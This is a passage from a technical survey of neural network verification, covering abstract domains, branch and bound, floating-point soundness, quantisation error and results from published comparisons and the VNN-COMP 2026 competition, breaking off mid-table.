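Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 60 robustness properties of a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons. AI2 proved 11 with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Switching from boxes to zonotopes helped far more than allowing 64 zonotopes instead of one. One reason may be that 64 zonotopes can keep both cases separate for only six ReLUs, since 2^6 = 64, and this network has 1,800 neurons. The running time grows polynomially with N, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

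### Splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input region before the analysis starts. For |x| on [-1, 1], one cut at 0 makes the interval bounds exact. On [-1, 0], the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second ranges over [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], the ReLUs swap roles and the result is the same. The theorem about |x| still holds, because it concerns the bounds from a single box.

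The alternative is to split a ReLU into its on and off cases, as the exact analysis with star sets does. Splitting k ReLUs gives up to 2^k cases, though many may be empty.

The sum x7 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) from the toy network shows the tradeoff between the number of parts and the tightness of the shape. Both x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1], and the true maximum of x7 is 2.

| Method | Parts | Upper bound |
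|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 4 |
| Intervals on a 2 × 2 grid | 4 | 3 |
| Intervals on a 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 2.5 |
| Intervals on a 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 2.1 |
| DeepZ or DeepPoly | 1 | 3 |
| Linear expressions, both ReLUs split | 4 | 2 |
| Two ReLUs enclosed jointly | 1 | 2 |

With squares of side s, the interval bound is 2 + s, so halving the error requires four times as many squares. With n inputs, it would require 2^n times as many. A verifier can save work by dividing only the squares whose bounds are too loose. Splitting the two ReLUs works better because it cuts the region along its diagonals, where the function bends. Since x7 is linear on each of the four parts, its bounds there are exact.

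Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network gives 32 boxes, while halving every pixel of a digit image would give 2^784. The verifier can rerun the same quick analysis on each box, and every range in the network can shrink at once. But halving the range of one pixel in an image usually changes very little. ReLU splitting avoids this problem because the number of possible cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, not inputs.

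### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now organise this search as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the current region with a quick relaxation. If they prove the property, close this case.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, split the region or a ReLU and start again on each part.

The verifier proves the property by closing every case. If it splits ReLUs, the search must end, at the latest when every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. In practice, most of the computation saved comes from cases that close while many of their ReLUs are still unstable.

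Charon, a verifier built by Anderson and colleagues, first searches the input region for a violating input by gradient descent. If it finds none, it attempts a proof, using a policy tuned on a set of training problems to choose the abstract domain and how many shapes to keep. If the proof fails, the policy chooses where to split the region, and Charon repeats the process on each part. The policy uses the point where the gradient search ended, since the property comes close to failing there. In their tests, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, which also splits input regions, by halving them.

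Tighter relaxations need fewer cases. Mao and colleagues compare the two kinds of relaxation on the maximum of d inputs, which a network can compute step by step:

y1 = x1, and yi = xi + ReLU(yi−1 − xi) for i from 2 to d.

With single-neuron relaxations, they count 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. The tightest layerwise relaxation needs only one.

Their count assumes the worst order of splitting and that a case stays open until all its ReLUs are stable. A good order can greatly reduce the number of cases. Suppose the inputs lie in [0, 1] and the goal is to prove that the maximum is at most 1. The verifier splits the last ReLU first. If it is off, the output is xd, which is at most 1, so this case closes whatever the other ReLUs do. If it is on, the output is yd−1, and the verifier splits the ReLU before it. This takes d cases, or 20 for 20 inputs. Much of the performance of branch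 and bound thus depends on which ReLU the verifier splits next.

Fewer cases don't always mean less time, because a joint relaxation takes much longer to compute than back-substitution. A verifier can compute joint relaxations once, before the search starts, and then use quicker bounds for the cases. Mao and colleagues report that earlier researchers got better overall performance this way.

### Adding split constraints to linear bounds

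Unlike an input split, a ReLU split usually cuts the input box at a slant, because its "on" case requires the neuron's input to be at least 0. Back-substitution still ends by plugging in the extreme values of the whole box, so its bounds also cover inputs outside the case.

When ReLU(x) is on, its output is x. If the input range is [-1, 1], back-substitution gives a lower bound of −1 for this case. The correct bound is 0, because x is never negative when the ReLU is on.

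β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN from 2021, corrects this in the same way that PyRAT uses the constraints on its noise symbols. It subtracts βx from the output, where the multiplier β is at least 0:

x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

With x still in [-1, 1], the lower bound is −1 for β = 0, −½ for β = ½ and 0 for β = 1. It falls as β increases past 1.

If the split neuron z is deep inside the network, the verifier subtracts βz when back-substitution reaches z's layer, or adds βz in the case "off", where z is at most 0. It then replaces z by an expression in earlier neurons, as with any other term. Each split ReLU has its own multiplier β, and gradient ascent tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes α. As in α-CROWN, the verifier can stop at any step, and with fixed ranges l and u the best bound it can reach equals that of the linear program, here with the split constraints added. A graphics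 processor can bound many cases at the same time.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty cases. Suppose two splits require x ≥ 0 and −x − ½ ≥ 0, which no x satisfies. Subtracting β times each left side from the output adds ½β to the lower bound. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can discard the case.

### Cuts along arbitrary hyperplanes

Ordinary input splits can fail even with two inputs. Write max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs in [0, 1], and try to prove that it never exceeds 1. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show what happens when a verifier keeps halving the range of x towards 1. After n halvings, the upper bound on the last part is

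1 + 1/(2^n + 1).

The upper bound starts at 1.5 and is about 1.001 after ten halvings, but it never reaches 1. Halving y as well doesn't help, because some box always contains the corner (1, 1). The line x = y passes through that box, so the ReLU remains unstable there. Proving a slightly weaker property, such as a maximum of at most 1.01, would take finitely many cuts.

A single cut along x = y settles the question. On one side the output is y and on the other it is x, and both are at most 1. Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, finds such cuts from the linear bounds that symbolic propagation already computes:

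1. Choose an unstable neuron and take the linear expressions in the inputs that bound it from below and above.
2. Divide the region into a part where the lower expression is at least 0, so the neuron is on, and a part where the upper expression is at most 0, so it is off. If the two expressions differ, there may be a third part in between, where the neuron can still be unstable.
3. For each part, choose new coordinates, one of which measures the distance from the cut. The cut is then an ordinary bound on one coordinate, and a small linear program over the inputs finds the ranges of the others.
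4. Run symbolic propagation in the new coordinates and then again in the old ones, keeping the best bounds from both runs.

The second run in step 4 is necessary even in the max example. In the new coordinates, the box around the part where y ≥ x still includes some inputs outside the original square, and the bound on the output remains 1.5. But the run in these coordinates shows that the ReLU is on, so the run in the old coordinates can simplify the output to y and give the exact bound of 1.

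Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks and found that DCut needed fewer parts in 93.5% of cases. On one property, DCut proved 17,532 parts and ReluVal 621,592. On another, DCut proved 64 and ReluVal 33,000. Some of this reduction may come from DCut's tighter relaxation of unstable ReLUs rather than from its slanted cuts. DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut, while ReluVal just halves an interval.

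## Rounding errors and whether a certified bound really holds

The proofs behind interval, zonotope and polyhedron bounds assume exact real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00000012 apart. Suppose a verifier proves that the winning class's score exceeds another class's by at least 0.0000001, and both scores lie between 1 and 2. This margin is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, so the program running the network may compute a tie or even give the other class the higher score.

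The verifier rounds when it computes its bounds, so a bound may be wrong even for the network as an exact mathematical function. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs differ from the exact ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact outputs despite its own rounding, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Most verifiers aim for theoretical soundness at best.

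### What soundness costs in each domain

For intervals, the remedy is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal digits, for example, ⅓ becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The interval widens slightly with each operation but always contains the exact result. It also contains the network's rounded result if the network does the same operations in the same order and format.

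The interval rule for activations is valid only if the function never decreases. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit implementation sometimes decreases. ReLU doesn't have this problem, because comparing a number with 0 involves no rounding.

A zonotope's coefficients need rounding, so DeepZ stores them as narrow intervals. Singh and colleagues do the same with the slope λ and offset μ of the ReLU rule. For example, a slope of ⅔ becomes the interval between the floating-point numbers on either side of it. DeepZ also widens each sum with extra error terms. For the 32-bit format, Szász and colleagues describe these as 2^-23 times the size of each of the two terms being added, plus the smallest positive number the format can represent. The extra terms allow the verifier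 to use higher precision than the network.

DeepPoly's expressions also get interval coefficients, which complicates back-substitution because the choice of expression depends on a coefficient's sign. In the toy network, x2 cancels exactly from the upper bound for x7, but with less convenient weights, rounding could leave a coefficient such as [-10^-9, 10^-9], which has no definite sign. In such cases, Singh and colleagues replace the whole term with a numerical bound, which loses little precision because the coefficient is close to 0.

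Rounding can cause a greater loss of precision for the sigmoid. It can make DeepPoly's upper line cross the curve, which happens often when perturbations are small. The verifier then uses a box instead, whose constant bounds don't capture how the output depends on the input.

Linear programs need a different approach, because solvers work in floating point and return only approximate solutions. But as in PyRAT's search for weights, any nonnegative weights give a valid bound, so the verifier can take the solver's weights, however inexact, and recompute the bound with outward rounding. For example, suppose x lies in [0, 1] and 3x ≤ 1, and the solver returns the weight 0.333 instead of ⅓. Then

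x = 0.333·3x + 0.001x ≤ 0.333 + 0.001 = 0.334,

which is valid and only slightly above the true maximum. For the same reason, rounding during α-CROWN's search for slopes does no harm, as long as the verifier computes the bounds from the chosen slopes soundly.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) point to published methods for safe solver bounds, but note that nobody had applied them to neural network verification. Solvers that use exact fractions also exist, but the verifier would have to derive the constraints exactly as well, and the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

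Lost speed is a major drawback of soundness, because sound arithmetic rules out fast standard software. GPUPoly does everything in interval arithmetic, so *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* had to replace existing matrix-product libraries with custom code. PyRAT's sound mode runs only on CPUs, and Lemesle and colleagues let users switch it off for faster analysis.

### The order of a sum

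The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In the 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds to 2^24. Adding 2^24 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 2^24, while 1 + 1 + 2^24 gives the exact sum, 2^24 + 2.

Outward rounding can fail when the network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. When adding two 1s and 2^24, a verifier that starts with the 1s never has to round, so its interval contains only 2^24 + 2. A network that starts with 2^24 rounds away both 1s and gets 2^24, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that DeepZ's extra error terms do not solve the problem either. With nine 1s and 2^24, a verifier that starts with the 1s lowers its bound by only about 4 to allow for rounding, but a network that starts with 2^24 rounds away all nine, so its result is below the bound.

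Deployed programs routinely change the order of additions. A graphics processor splits a sum among many parallel threads, and *TAO* (2025) lists these parallel sums, merged operations and scheduling as reasons why results vary. Some systems remove the variation, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

### Verified networks that give wrong answers

Jia and Rinard turned rounding into an attack on ordinary trained networks. They used small convolutional classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the problem to a commercial solver. The attack has three steps:

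1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed perturbation that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the allowed region, until the real program outputs a wrong label.

An attack that exploits rounding errors was tested on 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs, using five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. In 82 of these 320 cases, it found a misclassified image that the verifier MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. The attack picks images at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so these numbers don't show how often rounding affects ordinary images.

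Loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. An attacker who also chooses the weights can get around this. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores, one from a ReLU and the other fixed at 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic the ReLU always outputs 0 within the region, but its input comes right up to 0. CROWN proved the network robust, but in all five implementations rounding could push the ReLU's output above the fixed score. Multiplying both scores by 10^7 and clipping them makes them look like ordinary scores.

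A small safety margin does not guarantee that a certified bound holds, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. For example, proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 may not be enough.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that sums constants, such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The sum is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and it determines whether the network gives its normal labels or wrong ones. Accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other.

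Three more networks detect the order of addition. The hardest for verifiers, Order3, adds 512 ones, then adds a number such as 2^24, and then subtracts that number. Adding from left to right gives 512, but adding 2^24 first gives 0. Szász and colleagues ran these three networks in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and batch size (the number of images processed at once). They also ran ten verifier configurations on all four designs.

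| Hidden trigger | Environments that set it off | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | the targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With Order1, changing only the batch size, from 1 to 10 on the same graphics processor, raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Every verifier detected this trigger because the left-to-right sum involves rounding, which widens the verifier's interval. In Order2 and Order3, the left-to-right sum is exact, so the interval does not widen. DeepZ, DeepPoly and their two refined versions still detected Order2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck.

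No environment triggered Order3, so that failure remains hypothetical. The number-format trigger worked in practice, and every verifier tested missed it. The tests did not include GPUPoly, which is meant to cover all rounding modes and orders of execution. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of execution varies at random, despite explicit claims of such soundness.

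### Adding the network's rounding to the proof

A certifier that never rounds can still issue false certificates if the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code is formally proven correct. It computes an upper bound L on how fast the margin between two scores can change as the input moves, rather than propagating shapes, and certifies an image if the margin exceeds L·ε. Murray found certified images with differently labelled neighbours within distance ε. These distances were far too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but reached meaningful sizes in 16-bit formats.

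Finding the order of addition that gives the most extreme result may well be NP-hard, as Szász and colleagues suspect. But a verifier only needs a limit on the error, and numerical analysis has long had one. In any order, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(|x1| + … + |xn|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2^-24 in the 32-bit format. For nine 1s and 2^24 the limit is about 9, which is the amount that the worst order loses. Usually it is far too pessimistic, because rounding errors partly cancel.

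Murray carries error limits of this general kind through the network and requires that

margin > L·ε + E1 + E2,

where E1 limits the rounding error at the given image and E2 limits it at any other image in the region. The new test rejected every false certificate that Murray had constructed. On ordinary test images in 32-bit arithmetic, the share certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits and from 83.65% to 82.16% for pictures of clothing. For colour photographs, which have 3,072 inputs instead of 784, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%.

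Part of this loss is avoidable. If the network also runs in 64-bit arithmetic on the given image, Murray can measure the error there and use a much smaller E1. For colour photographs, the share of images both classified correctly and certified then falls only from 35.95% to 25.57%. Measuring the error this way does not help with E2, which has to cover images that have not been run through the network.

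In float16, the method certified no test images. The unit roundoff u is 2^-11 in this format, so n·u exceeds 1 for n = 3,072 inputs and the rounding-error bounds become useless. A verifier based on intervals, zonotopes or polyhedra could subtract the same kind of error bound from its certified margin, but it would face the same problem in low precision.

### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

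Rounding also complicates claims that a property is false. In the annual verification competition, a tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, the region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. With a tolerance of 10^-4, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample even though the property is true, so the competition could accept both "true" and "false" as correct answers.

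Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the new rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using an ordinary processor and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks.

- If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points.
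- If the output violates the property only with an allowance of up to 10^-4, the result goes into a separate class. The tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

The separate class exists because a genuine counterexample near the boundary may give slightly different outputs in the tool and in the reference program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so a borderline case could change class on another system. Standardizing the software only makes the verdict reproducible. The rule also doesn't check proofs directly, so if rounding leads a tool to a false proof, the error goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

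### Quantisation error

If a network computes with integers, the order of addition doesn't matter, because integer sums are exact as long as they fit the format. Jia and Rinard suggest a related remedy for floating-point programs. If all activations are multiples of s and all weights are multiples of t, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s·t, so rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s·t removes any error smaller than half of s·t.

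Quantised networks store weights and activations as small integers, mainly to save memory and time. Quantisation changes the outputs, so a proof about the original network does not automatically hold for the quantised one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) passes one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then bounds the difference between the outputs.

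A quantised neuron rounds its value to the nearest integer and then clamps it to a range from 0 to some maximum C. Its graph is a staircase with flat ends. A verifier could enclose the rounding and the clamping separately, with a new noise symbol for each, but Debbas and colleagues enclose both together with a single symbol. Take an input x in [-2, 2] and C of at least 2. Their rule gives

y = (4/7)x + 3/7 + (5/7)·εnew.

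The output can therefore lie up to 0.71 above or below the central line. Rounding first and then applying DeepZ's ReLU rule would allow a deviation of up to 0.875 in each direction and add two symbols. Debbas and colleagues prove that no other pair of parallel lines encloses the staircase more tightly.

Another version uses constrained zonotopes and adds two constraints for each neuron that needs an enclosure, here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 2. Adding further constraints to get the tightest convex shape narrowed the output ranges by less than 0.6%. Leaving them out made the analysis 35–46% faster.

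On the collision-avoidance networks, Debbas and colleagues compared plain and constrained zonotopes with a polyhedra-based method from the verifier QEBVerif. Plain zonotopes were almost 300 times as fast on average and gave reasonable bounds. For the two smallest input regions, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower on average and took 65–80% less time, though the gains varied with the number of bits. For larger regions, the polyhedra-based method gave narrower bounds.

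## Measured precision and running time

A fair comparison changes only the domain and keeps the network, the properties and the computer fixed. The AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly papers, all from ETH Zurich, reported such comparisons in 2018 and 2019. Their running times are out of date because code and hardware have become much faster and the networks they tested are small by current standards. Their findings about which domain proves more, and in which cases, are less dated.

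### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra in AI2

Gehr and colleagues took ten digit images and ten colour photographs. In each image, they let any pixel within δ of full white brighten by any amount up to white, using six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085. This gave 60 properties for digits and 60 for photographs.

On the nine-layer digit classifier, boxes proved 11 properties and zonotopes 43. All 11 box proofs were for tiny regions, with δ at 0.005 or below, while zonotopes proved at least half of the properties at every δ. The gap was smaller on a photograph classifier of the same size, where boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes 35.

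Convolutional networks showed the same pattern. For images of digits, boxes proved none of the properties once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes still proved 80% of them at 0.025 and 0.045. For photographs, the two domains proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ.

Gehr and colleagues give no results for polyhedra, because the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks, which have three layers of 20 neurons. With zonotopes, AI2 needed less than ten seconds per property on average, even on much larger fully connected digit classifiers.

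The AI2 paper also reports results for Reluplex, a complete verifier, run with a limit of one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties. With six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, and Reluplex proved 3. With nine layers, the counts were 45 and 0, although Reluplex found some counterexamples. Without a time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved. Complete verifiers have improved greatly since then, mostly by using fast bounds like AI2's inside their search.

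### DeepZ and DeepPoly

DeepZ's best-known result is on a convolutional digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons. For ε = 0.1, Singh and colleagues proved 97% of the robustness properties, in 133 seconds on average. This success rate is due as much to the network as to zonotopes, because the team had trained the network with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to prove robust.

The result also depends heavily on ε. On a similar network with 34,688 neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of cases at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while its average running time rose from 5 to 17 seconds.

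On a small digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as the equally precise Fast-Lin.

Singh and colleagues then compared DeepZ with DeepPoly:

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly up to 4 times as fast |
| Digits, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly up to 2.5 times as fast |
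| Digits, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | DeepPoly over twice as fast |
| Digits, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | DeepPoly over twice as fast |
| Digits, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s against 61 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s against 88 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s against 400 s |
| Photographs, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s against 331 s |

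In the last four rows, DeepZ's time comes first. Those networks were all trained with DiffAI.

DeepPoly was more precise and faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks. It also left fewer neurons unstable on both digit classifiers where Singh and colleagues counted them.

On convolutional networks, DeepPoly was slower every time, because the zonotope code made better use of the many zero coefficients.

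Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise on their benchmarks, but their results include a few exceptions. One is the fifth row of the table. Another is a small convolutional digit classifier trained with DiffAI, on which DeepZ proved slightly more for ε up to 0.1. But at ε = 0.12, DeepZ proved only 53% and DeepPoly 70%. Small exceptions are to be expected because neither domain's ReLU enclosure contains the other's.

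A further experiment shows how much the initial enclosure of the inputs matters. The verifier had to prove that a classifier recognises a certain image of a 3 after each pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image is then rotated by any angle between -45 and 65 degrees. The rotated images do not form a box of pixel values, so the verifier has to enclose them all before DeepPoly can start.

| Boxes passed to DeepPoly | Angle steps used to compute each box | Total time | Proved |
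|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | yes |

The proof needed many boxes and a tight fit for each one. DeepPoly itself was the same in all four attempts.

### The same domains in newer code

In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present Neuton, a compiler that turns a short description of a domain into a working verifier. Every domain runs on the same underlying code, so the comparison between domains is cleaner than most. They tested eight analyses on 32 classifiers of digits and photographs.

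On average, intervals proved 23% of the properties, ZID 51% and DeepPoly 74%. ZID is a new hybrid that uses zonotopes in the early layers, intervals in the middle and DeepPoly at the end. It was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks and faster than DeepZ on 28, but it proved more properties than plain intervals on only 22. On some networks, intervals alone were precise enough.

Another of the eight analyses kept both a zonotope and DeepPoly's bounds for every neuron. It was exactly as precise as DeepPoly alone and slower on every network, although such combinations can help on small examples.

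Singh, Sarita and colleagues also varied the number of layers DeepPoly back-substitutes through. Precision generally kept improving with more layers on networks with ordinary training, but on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks it improved at first and then levelled off, so a verifier could stop early on those networks without losing precision.

Speed comparisons have changed more than precision comparisons. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a run of 750,000 queries on one digit classifier took 8.08 times as long with DeepPoly as with DeepZ, and 9.54 times as long as with intervals. DeepZ therefore took only about 1.2 times as long as intervals, much less than expected from the number of multiplications.

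A verifier's running time can depend more on its implementation than on its abstract domain. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that much of a verifier's work is determining which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them, and that this work depends only on the network's architecture. Their system, Scepter, does it once per architecture and reuses the resulting program for other weights and input regions. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds.

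On ordinary processors, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times as fast as ERAN, the ETH group's own software, and DeepZ 522 times as fast. On graphics processors, it ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN. It also completed DeepPoly on image classifiers with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000. (Completing an analysis doesn't mean that its bounds are tight enough to prove anything.)

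The speed leads to more proofs when the verifier splits the input region, even with no change of domain. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 80 properties of a small control network with six inputs and ran the same splitting procedure twice, computing DeepPoly bounds first with auto_LiRPA and then with Scepter. The procedure settled 12 properties with auto_LiRPA within the limit of 25 seconds each, and all 80 with Scepter within 19 seconds each, bounding a median of 6.27 million subregions per second with Scepter.

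### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the broadest picture of current tools. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, under which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Finishing faster within the time limit earns no bonus.

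The organisers grouped related problems into benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool got 100 points and the others got a proportional share. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, so the maximum score was 2,400. The organisers ran all tools themselves, on rented machines that cost about the same. Each team could choose a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) or one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU.

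These are seven of the 13 entries:

| Tool | Shapes used | Machine | Properties proved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | GPU | 1,982 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | a mix including zonotopes and star sets, with splitting | GPU | 1,947 | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | GPU | 1,586 | 1813.6 |
| NNV | star sets | GPU | 1,028 | 1149.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | GPU | 878 | 1055.5 |
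| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | CPU | 544 | 665.3 |
| nnenum | star sets | CPU | 683 | 489.3 |

Vibecheck was a new tool that its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came within 3% of the winner. α,β-CROWN placed first and PyRAT third, as they had among seven tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). NeuralSAT, which combines abstraction with techniques from logic solvers, fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026.

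SuperSimple is the most informative entry for judging shapes. Its developer kept it minimal to show how many problems a simple method can solve. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops without a result if neither is tight enough. It uses the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, a small difference for a task that can be done by search without any enclosing shape. The difference was much larger for proofs, where SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Much of that difference probably comes from splitting, but not all of it, because α,β-CROWN also adds constraints to tighten its bounds, uses integer programming on smaller networks, and ran on a GPU.

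Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, times out on some problems. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen ran it on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5% of them, and the rate for individual networks ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%.

### Why the scores rank tools and not domains

The scores don't measure the domains themselves, since tools that use the same domain can score very differently. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but PyRAT scored 758 points more, mostly because it covered more benchmarks. The organisers count 24 benchmarks for PyRAT and 13 for CORA. CORA averaged 81 points per counted benchmark and PyRAT 76. This average may overstate CORA's performance, because the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every problem there.

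Penalties for wrong answers can also outweigh the benefit of a good domain. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, and the organisers counted 58 of nnenum's results as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. As a result, nnenum scored below SuperSimple despite proving 139 more properties.

The extreme case is Agate, a new tool that uses intervals and splits the input region. The organisers credit it with 254 proved properties, but 955 of its results counted as incorrect and its score was 0. Its developer traced part of the problem to a last-minute fault in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. The score therefore does not measure how well intervals work with splitting.

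The competition counts some results as proofs even though they aren't. SobolBox, which scored 450.8, samples the network at many points and searches near the extremes. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 of them because a tool loses points for such a claim only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its score doesn't measure star sets alone.

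Some teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks. NNV's developers chose the starting method for each benchmark based on the size of its networks and inputs, while NeuralSAT's developers did no tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions.

An experiment that changes only the shape, such as the count of linear programs for hexatopes and octatopes, is a better way to judge a domain than competition rankings. The rankings are more useful for estimating whether a user's network can be verified in the time available.

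### What each domain costs

In the table below, the network has L layers of N neurons each, and p is the number of generators. The time formulas omit constant factors. The formulas for intervals and DeepPoly are from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, and the rest follow from how each method works.

| Domain | Time | Memory | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | L·N² | two numbers per neuron | only the size of the network |
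| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | L·N²·p | N·p coefficients | inputs that vary, unstable neurons |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | L²·N³ | two N × N matrices during back-substitution | depth and width |
| α-CROWN | as CROWN, for every gradient step | also the slopes and the values needed for gradients | number of steps, unstable neurons |
| Triangle with linear programming | one linear program per bound | all layers' equations, three inequalities per unstable ReLU | number of bounds wanted, size of the network |
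| Star sets, approximate | up to two linear programs per possibly unstable neuron | generators and all constraints so far | unstable neurons |
| Star sets, exact | up to 2^k stars for k unstable neurons | one description per star | unstable neurons, exponentially |
| Full polyhedra | exponential in the worst case | up to exponentially many faces or corners | number of dimensions |

The memory column leaves out the network's own weights, which every method needs.

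An example makes the first three rows easier to compare. Take ten fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons and count the multiplications, in billions, needed to bound every neuron from below and above:

| Domain | 5 inputs, 10% of neurons unstable | 1,000 inputs, 10% unstable | 1,000 inputs, all unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
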